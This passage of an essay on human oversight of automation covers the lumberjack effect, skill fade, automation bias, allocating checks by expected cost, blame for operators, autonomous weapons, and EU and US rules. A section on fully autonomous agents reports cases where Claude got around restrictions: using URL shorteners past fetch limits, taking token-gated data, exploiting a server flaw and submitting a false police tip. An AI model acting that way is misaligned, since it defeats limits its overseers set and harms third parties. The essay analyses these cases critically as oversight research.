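The most specific advice in the meta-analysis is about where to stop automating. The researchers looked at six experiments that compared a machine that gathers and analyses information with one that also recommends or chooses an action. The average τ across them was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers concluded that operators become much more vulnerable once a machine takes over some of the choosing.

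They attributed this to the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read. An operator can accept a recommendation without thinking about the state of the process. Choosing an action requires that thinking, and the operator still has the resulting knowledge if the machine fails.

The figure of −.90 is much less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments have a result for performance after a failure (−.82 and −1). Both came from the same group in Berlin, and Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, who also co-wrote the meta-analysis, worked on each of them. Endsley and Kaber's results also fit the explanation poorly. In their experiment, letting the computer select the option raised situation awareness, and letting it carry out the action harmed performance after a failure.

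Designers still have reason to be careful at the boundary, because a person who has chosen an action has at least considered the alternatives. But the meta-analysis undermines the older advice to pick a medium level of automation. It found no level below which automation brought benefits without risk, and each step up seemed to add some risk.

### The dispute over trained crews

Jamieson and Skraaning had already objected that only four of the meta-analysis's 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. Their table of those four shows that the meta-analysis can reveal little about experts. With more automation, airline pilots did better in routine work (τ = 1), while military personnel routing simulated drones did worse (τ = −.82). Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and its τ was 0.

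That zero does not rule out an effect. According to Endsley, the 20 controllers tended to do better by hand than with an aid that had failed (p = .14), a result the ranking method treats as a tie. A larger study might have found a real disadvantage, or the trend might have disappeared.

Jamieson and Skraaning's table also included their own experiment, which they later described in full in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight crews of licensed nuclear operators worked in a full control room simulator. They tested the plant's pressure relief valves with the help of a computerised procedure system, which each crew used at four degrees of automation, starting from manual. During each test one relief valve stuck open, the same kind of fault as at Three Mile Island. The operators were supposed to notice and close a second valve to block the leak.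 Later disturbances and an automatic reactor shutdown exposed the fault again.

The crews' measured situation awareness rose with more automation, and the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in that measure (p = .01). More automation did not make the crews slower or less successful at handling the fault, and it had no detectable effect on workload.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued that the experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns an assistant that stops or gives a wrong instruction. They argued that the valve had failed while the procedure system kept working, and a working system might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also noted that the experiment had not originally been planned as a test of the effect. It did not measure routine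 performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures.

Wickens and colleagues also criticized the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings partly measured general knowledge of the plant, since an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They wanted a test of what operators knew about the plant's state as the fault developed. They also gave more weight than Jamieson and Skraaning to the operators' own opinions, because the crews reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

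Eight crews is a small sample for showing that an effect is absent. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' difference scores. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios and still found no effect, with p-values of .78 for response time and .70 for task performance. They put the statistical power of this larger analysis at 94%. The extra data addressed the sample-size concern well, but could not address the objection that the assistant had never given bad advice.

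Jamieson and Skraaning next questioned the narrow definition of failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) used three aviation events to show that automation can cause trouble in many ways besides suddenly stopping. For example, it may run as programmed but on data from a faulty sensor, as MCAS did. In the nuclear experiment, the procedure system could not get past the stuck valve, so to the crew the automation had stalled, even though its software was working.

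In a reply, also from 2024, Endsley accepted the stuck valve as a realistic failure but agreed with the rest of the criticism. Endsley added that crews who had already met one stuck valve would have expected another in the next three scenarios, and that stepping through a checklist without competing tasks is unlikely to put anyone out of the loop. Endsley also argued that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few studies that fail to find it do not refute it.

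As evidence from outside the laboratory, Endsley cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, 58% of which included problems with awareness or being out of the loop. The list shows that trained crews can lose track of an automated system, but not that the risk grows with the degree of automation, because it leaves out flights on which automation prevented an accident or crews recovered easily.

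Skraaning and Jamieson replied that their operators had handled several problems at once, and that many crews did not learn the solution from one scenario to the next. They accepted that critics could add other conditions, such as competing tasks or poor displays, but said this would make the lumberjack effect less general than its supporters had claimed.

The dispute leaves open whether experienced crews' performance suffers as much as students' when their assistant itself fails. A convincing test would give crews an assistant that works well for a long time and then, once and without warning, recommends a wrong step. It would compare several degrees of automation and measure both routine work and recovery. None of the studies in this exchange did all of that. Until one does, a plant designer has good reason to test a new assistant with the plant's own crews before relying on predictions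 from student experiments.

### Skills that fade

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours, which is too short to measure how skills fade over months or years. Field studies can measure this, but researchers have to separate the effect of automation from other changes in the workplace.

Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published the most discussed recent example in 2025. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths in the bowel on live video during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

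| Type of examination | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A drop of that size matters to patients because adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer. Bainbridge's argument predicts such a drop.

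But the study was not a randomised trial, and the fall in detection may have another cause. Detection with AI, in the last row of the table, was also lower than detection before AI was introduced, although such systems usually raise it in trials. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried, or the mix of patients may have changed. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the highlight and searched less actively without it, a habit that could be reversed faster than a lost skill could be regained.

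Aviation has better evidence on which skills fade. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well by hand, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who said they let their minds wander while the automation was flying tended to have more of these problems.

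In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a simulated landing approach by hand, without the flight director, which shows where to steer. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, flew less precisely. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or time since flight school did.

The two studies are compatible because a pilot can lose some precision and still control an aircraft safely. Together they support Bainbridge's premises about manual skill and knowledge, but they suggest different remedies. Regular hand flying can maintain precision. Pilots also need to practice keeping track of the flight, and they can do some of this with the autopilot engaged by predicting what the aircraft should do next and checking whether it does.

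### When people and capable systems decide together

Operators often share decisions with a machine that is still working, and they may follow its advice despite good evidence against it. This tendency is called automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe it in incidents with Tesla cars, airliners, and Army and Navy air defences, and warn that it can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands from Claude Code may have shown the same bias. People can also wrongly reject good advice.

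Both mistakes matter when a person reviews a machine's answers. Let a be the share of answers that the machine gets right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. The reviewer improves the overall result only if

c × (1 − a) > s × a

For a reviewer who corrects half of the machine's errors, this gives:

| Machine's accuracy | Largest share of right answers the reviewer can spoil without making things worse |
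|---|---|
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

As machines improve, reviewers have to become much more selective about when they intervene. Someone who improved the results of last year's system can make the results of this year's worse, even if their skill hasn't declined.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT reviewed 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). It usually did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

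In one experiment, people identifying bird species from photographs were 81% accurate, the AI was 73% accurate, and the two together were 90% accurate. The people knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong. In another, people spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate, little better than guessing, while the AI was 73% accurate. Together they were 69% accurate, because people could not tell which of the AI's answers to change.

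The MIT review covers experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, most of which involved classifying or predicting with systems far weaker than today's. It found a small average gain from combining people with AI on tasks such as writing, but it had too few such experiments to rule out chance. The review's averages are therefore mostly of historical interest, although the reason behind them still applies.

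Later studies with language models found the same problem in medicine. In a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 typically scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could consult it often had access to a better answer than their own and didn't use it.

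Members of the public did much worse with language models than the models did alone when Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford asked 1,298 people to work out what might be wrong in medical scenarios. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but people using them did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people using their usual sources. Many left out symptoms when describing the case or failed to pick the right suggestion from several in the model's reply. A more accurate model would not fix either problem unless it also asked better questions.

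Changing how people and the system exchange opinions can recover part of the loss. In a 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, a language model and a clinician each produced a diagnosis, and the model then listed where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored about 85% if they saw the model's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, against 75% with conventional resources. The model alone scored about 90%. Pointing out disagreements seems to have helped clinicians use the model's knowledge, but there was still no sign that they improved on its answers.

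Another approach is to direct people's effort to the cases where it is likely to matter. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women used AI to assign each scan a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Results published in 2025 showed that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the comparison group, with 44% fewer readings by radiologists in the AI-supported group. Follow-up results in 2026 showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings, so the lighter workload had not led to more missed tumours. The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so its results don't measure how much the radiologists added.

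## How much independence to grant

In the Swedish screening trial, software decided which scans got a second reader, but a radiologist still looked at every scan. One hospital might let the software clear low-risk scans alone, while another might refuse to let it sort scans at all. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, complained that engineers had recognised the problem of dividing roles between people and machines more than 60 years earlier but had made little progress on it. One reason is that people who disagree often argue about different things, some about accuracy and others about responsibility. Some also hold that certain decisions belong to people even if a machine would decide better.

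### Command follows responsibility

Billings based the principles of human-centred automation on a legal fact. US aviation rules make the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and grant almost unlimited authority to match. The other principles follow from this:

1. Someone who is responsible for a flight must be in command of it.
2. To command, the pilot needs an active role, either flying the aircraft or managing the machines that fly it.
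3. To play that role, the pilot needs a steady flow of information about the flight.
4. Automation can fail, so the pilot must be able to monitor it.
5. The automation must be predictable, because a pilot recognises a failure as a departure from normal behaviour.
6. People fail too, so the automation should also monitor the pilot.
7. The pilot and the automation must each know what the other is trying to do, or neither can monitor the other.

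These principles rule out some designs that would be acceptable if only accuracy mattered. For example, an autopilot that flew slightly better than others but often changed its methods without warning would violate the fifth principle.

Billings also wanted to keep pilots in command for the practical reason that weather and equipment can go wrong in ways no designer has foreseen. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled all the hydraulics that moved the control surfaces. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the runway at Sioux City, where 184 of the 296 people aboard survived the crash landing. Six years later, NASA landed an airliner with software that steered by engine thrust alone, but engineers wrote that software after a crew had shown that it was needed.

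The legal premise is easier to attack, because legislators can change who is responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how an approved car drives itself, and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the car is driving itself. If responsibility can move to the company, it is no longer a reason that the operator must be in command. Fighters also have automatic ground collision avoidance because a pilot who has passed out cannot command the aircraft.

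A defender of Billings can answer that the principles still set conditions for holding an operator responsible. The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed, so Boeing had not given them the information that command requires. The principles are also compatible with a machine that rarely interferes. Jalaeian and colleagues, who want automation to defer to people, recommend the "minimum viable technology assertiveness". A system that waits until the last second to pull a fighter up is at about the minimum for an automatic rescue.

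### Assist the driver or replace the driver

Google gave up on cars that share the driving with a person after watching its own staff use them. In 2012 it lent cars that could drive themselves on motorways to employees outside the project, who had promised to watch the road at all times. A camera recorded one of them turning round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for a laptop that could charge a phone. John Krafcik, who later ran the business under the name Waymo, said in 2017 that other drivers had napped or put on make-up. After the trial, the company set out to build cars that never need a passenger to drive.

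One argument against shared driving is that it relies on people to watch for rare mistakes, which they do badly. The danger is greatest when the car drives well enough to win the driver's trust but still sometimes needs the driver to step in. A driver stays alert if the system makes a mistake every few minutes, and isn't needed if it never makes one. On this view, carmakers should build systems that either assist a person who is still driving or do all the driving. Toyota's research institute calls these approaches Guardian and Chauffeur.

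Crash data give the argument some support. Automatic emergency braking, which helps a driver who is still driving, prevents about half of crashes into the vehicle ahead. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found no convincing evidence that systems which steer and control speed under a driver's supervision prevent crashes. Waymo reported that its driverless cars, in 96 million miles up to June 2025, had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 80% fewer with any injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads.

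Waymo calculated those figures itself, and the human drivers in the comparison include drunk drivers and people in old cars without emergency braking. The mileage is also too small to compare deaths. American drivers have about 1.2 fatalities per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about one in that distance. Still, the difference in injuries is too large for these problems to explain easily, and it shows that removing the driver can work. It does not show that shared driving is worse than ordinary driving, because the figures don't compare those two.

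Critics of the all-or-nothing approach point out that most drivers cannot choose it. Robotaxis run in a limited number of cities, and someone who drives 300 miles across open country can buy only a driver-assistance system. People also remain part of a driverless system. In Austin, a remote assistant's wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a school bus. Waymo's defenders can reply that a remote assistant has time to think while the car is stopped, whereas a driver at 65 miles an hour may have two seconds.

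That reply also limits the argument to machines that cannot wait for a person. A coding agent can pause for an hour until its user returns, so sharing work with it is not dangerous in the same way as sharing control of a car. The problem for its users is instead how many questions it asks.

### When people's corrections add errors

Psychologists have been comparing experts with simple formulas since the 1950s. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 of these comparisons, which mostly involved predictions about patients and other people. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly more accurate in only eight studies.

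Studies of people who can overrule a formula are especially relevant to the design of overrides. A 2018 study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li examined 15 companies that had introduced a test for job applicants. The more often managers ignored the test's recommendations, the sooner their hires tended to leave. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found much the same among judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. When the judges overruled an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, while the other 10% did better.

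The psychologist Paul Meehl described the best argument for keeping a human override. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he broke his leg this morning. No formula can include every such fact, and the observer would be foolish to ignore this one. But people too readily believe they have found such an exception. A manager who likes an applicant, for example, can always find something that the test left out.

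Another objection is that the person may have a different goal from the one the formula was designed for. Hoffman and colleagues measured how long employees stayed, but a manager might prefer someone who stays for six months and is kind to customers. Counting that manager's override as an error assumes that length of stay is the right goal.

Neither objection justifies giving everyone the same power to override. The results for judges suggest recording each person's overrides, checking how they turned out and leaving the power with those who improve the results. This requires many similar cases with measurable outcomes, which courts have but nuclear control rooms do not.

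### The expected-cost rule

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a way to decide whether a person or a machine should do a job such as detecting failures. The designer estimates how often each would miss a real problem and how often each would raise a false alarm. The designer also needs the probability that a problem is present and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. If the benefits are folded into the costs, the calculation for each candidate is

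expected cost = p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F

where p is the probability of a problem, m is the share of problems the candidate misses, M is the cost of a miss, f is the share of harmless cases that set off a false alarm, and F is the cost of a false alarm. The job goes to the candidate with the lower expected cost.

Suppose an office uses an AI agent and needs someone or something to check its actions before they run. One action in 100 is harmful, and blocking a harmless one costs €10 in delay. Letting the agent delete the wrong file costs €100, because the office has a backup. Letting it send a payment to a fraudster costs €10,000, because the office won't get the money back. These numbers and the error rates in the table are invented.

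| Who checks | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Expected cost per file deletion (reversible) | Expected cost per payment (irreversible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10% | 1% | €0.20 | €10.10 |
| Alert person | 5% | 3% | €0.35 | €5.30 |
| Tired person | 15% | 3% | €0.45 | €15.30 |
| Machine and alert person, either of whom can block | 0.5% | 4% | €0.40 | €0.89 |

The machine should check the deletions, since an alert person's extra false alarms cost more than the misses they prevent. For the payments, the alert person is better than the machine. The answer changes where the two expected costs are equal:

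M = (0.99 × €10 × 0.02) ÷ (0.01 × 0.05) = €396

So the machine should check any action whose failure costs less than about €400, and the person should check the rest. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, the threshold would rise to about €4,000, because the person would block more harmless actions and catch fewer harmful ones. Paying the person for their time would raise it further.

The row for the tired person matters most in practice. Once the person both misses more than the machine and raises more false alarms, the machine is the better checker however bad a miss or a false alarm would be, even for the payments. If an action is irreversible, that is therefore a reason to choose the checker with the fewest misses, whether human or machine. In Anthropic's test, people missed most of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught most of them.

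A designer who considers only one checker or the other may overlook the better option in the last row, which is to use both. Using both costs too much for deletions but cuts the expected cost of payments by more than 80% compared with the alert person alone. The 0.5% figure assumes that the two make mistakes independently (10% of 5%). Real checkers often find the same cases hard, so the true benefit would be smaller.

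The rule has two weaknesses that better data alone would not fix. It treats error rates as fixed, although giving the machine most of the work may change how well the person does the rest. The lumberjack effect is one version of this concern. The rule also compares averages, so many small gains can outweigh a one-in-a-million disaster. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss other criteria. A cautious designer might, for instance, choose the arrangement with the least bad worst case.

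### Blame for the nearest person

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the company behind it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France 447, who had limited control over what the automation did and took much of the public blame.

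The legal response to the fatal crash in Tempe followed the same pattern. A prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, although the company's decisions had contributed to the crash. The safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, reported in 2022 on 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies rely on people to catch errors and bias, which experiments show they mostly cannot do. The requirement also does harm, because an agency can defend a weak algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off on its output, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

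Green's critics can argue that a poor check is better than none. If a benefits office is going to use an algorithm anyway, an official who catches one error in five still helps some of the people whose cases were wrong, and an applicant who wants to appeal needs a person to talk to. Sometimes the operator also deserves some blame, as in Tempe, where the operator had a television programme on.

Green would put the burden of proof on agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, give evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the plan to public review. Officials could still check individual cases, but their presence would no longer count as a safeguard until someone had tested it. This is the strongest part of the proposal, though it would be slow, and an agency could still test its reviewers under easier conditions than they would face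 on the job.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed test of the overseer's position. The test comes from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an overseer is effective only with the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own state (which an exhausted person lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. The Tempe operator had the power to intervene, with a steering wheel and a brake, and a court that asks only whether the operator could have braked looks at only that one of the four conditions. But the software's warning came too late to use, and hours of watching a car drive itself are bad for both attention and motivation.

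Faas and colleagues also had 12 people check an AI system's marking of student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to work out where the system was weak or to concentrate on borderline marks. An employer who orders staff to review everything may therefore get worse oversight than one who lets them choose what to check.

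In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) propose that software decide which outputs a person must review. In their design, a program writes medication instructions for patients, and automatic checks flag hard-to-read text, missing warnings or a dose that contradicts the prescription. A human must review anything flagged before the patient sees it. Supervisors also watch for trends, such as reviewers repeatedly correcting the same kind of mistake. The design gives reviewers real authority over a manageable number of cases, but it has not yet been tested in a user study, and reviewers never see errors that the automatic checks miss.

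### Weapons and decisions reserved for people

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that machines should inform decisions to fire but never make them. In 2009 Ramos, an Army Ranger, was 20 hours into a firefight in Afghanistan when reports from snipers, a machine-gun team and radio intercepts all seemed to indicate an approaching enemy. Ramos authorised a shot that hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Software might have spotted a contradiction in the reports that day. But a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and Ramos thinks that telling these apart requires an understanding of intention and context that pattern-matching cannot supply.

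Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. The argument is therefore mainly about what machines are able to do, and like Billings's argument about unforeseen failures, it weakens as machines improve. The opening story can also support either side, because an experienced leader with every advantage still got it wrong.

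Others would object even to a perfectly accurate weapon. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine should not hold the power of life and death over people because it cannot understand what it is taking away. The objection is also about accountability. Ramos told the commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his own, and no weapon can take responsibility in a way that matters to a victim's family.

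The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the main argument on the other side. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion, and a robot that has none of these and can risk holding its fire might eventually kill fewer. If it did, reserving the decision for people would mean more innocent deaths for the sake of a principle. Some opponents of autonomous weapons would accept that. Others doubt that anyone could show that robots would kill fewer civilians, because an enemy who learns how a weapon identifies targets will change what its sensors detect, and tests on a range don't include such an enemy.

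Supporters of autonomous weapons also say that the commander who launches one remains accountable. That works for a weapon that hunts radar transmitters in a small area for ten minutes, but much less well for one that roams for a day and picks targets its commander never imagined. That commander would be held accountable for choices that no person made, much like Elish's operators.

### Fully autonomous AI agents

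Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face apply a similar argument to software in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They grade agents by how much control the user gives up, from programs whose output has no effect on what runs next to systems that can write and run new code without limits set by people. They argue that the risks to people grow with each step. For example, an agent that drafts messages can embarrass its user, and letting it also send them and write its own tools adds the risk that it will leak a customer database.

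In 1980, computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America. People checked the warning against other systems and found that it was false. The incident is a good example of why irreversible actions need independent checks, though few agents do anything comparable to launching missiles.

An opponent can argue that autonomy is the wrong thing to restrict, because an agent in a sealed computer can write any code without hurting anyone, and users get better work from agents they interrupt less. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The company concluded that models could handle more independence than their users gave them, and that effective oversight means being able to step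 in when it matters, without approving every action.

The sealed computer, however, is a limit set by people, so Mitchell and colleagues need not object to it. Their position is best read as a demand for limits that the agent cannot remove. Anthropic's own figures show why approval alone will not provide such limits. People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions that its business customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on complex tasks, such as finding unknown security flaws, where mistakes would be harder to spot.

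*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published in October, describes four kinds of cases in which Claude did things on real websites and servers that nobody had intended. In two, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It accessed data that required a token or a fee, and it used URL-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. In the other two, it exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

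These cases support Mitchell and colleagues most, because a restriction doesn't limit an agent that can get around it. They also support the argument that the operator must be in command, but an operator can only stop something they know about. In one case, involving a false tip about an unsolved murder, The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. The model had been trying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), so no user was waiting to approve or refuse each step.

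The cases show that anyone who would let the better judge decide must be careful about what "better" means. An agent can be excellent at finding data and still be wrong to take data from behind a paywall, and a test that scores only the result will reward the workaround. But the cases do not show that a person checking each action would have done better, or how often agents behave this way, since Anthropic described examples and gave no rate. The cases also support Green's argument, because the institution changed the risk by removing access, which did not depend on anyone's vigilance.

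### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law already requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess borrowers or mark exams. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

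- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last item fits a factory robot better than a credit-scoring program, where being able to reverse a decision matters more. For systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake, as two Patriot batteries did.

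Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. The duty depends on what a system is for, so a general coding agent normally falls outside it.

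### US Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense rewrote Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. The department has deliberately left "appropriate" flexible so that the level can differ between weapons and situations.

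The directive requires realistic testing of weapons, including against opponents who adapt. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or ask the operator for further instructions. Operators need training, a display that shows the weapon's status clearly, and plain procedures for switching its functions on and off.

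Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Patriot's automatic mode, which produced the best-documented failures of supervision in an air defence system, appears to qualify for this exemption. The requirements for testing, training and displays still apply to exempt systems.

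The policy is under strain as the Pentagon buys more autonomous systems. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo sets near-term deadlines for that work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

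### What the rules leave open about operators

Neither text states how many errors an operator must catch. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but an overseer who knows about the bias can still approve a command without reading it after reviewing fifty others. Jerry and colleagues note that the Act offers little guidance on building effective oversight into a system. The Act doesn't limit how many decisions one person may review in an hour or require testing whether reviewers notice planted mistakes. The American directive requires training and realistic trials, but a weapon could pass those trials with operators who are fresh, know they are being tested and expect something to go wrong.

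Both texts also treat the power to intervene as much the same everywhere. A recruiter can take a day to reconsider a rejected application, while a Patriot crew had about a minute to judge the Tornado. Each might have a working override, full training and a clear display, but the law would barely address the difference in how long they have to decide.
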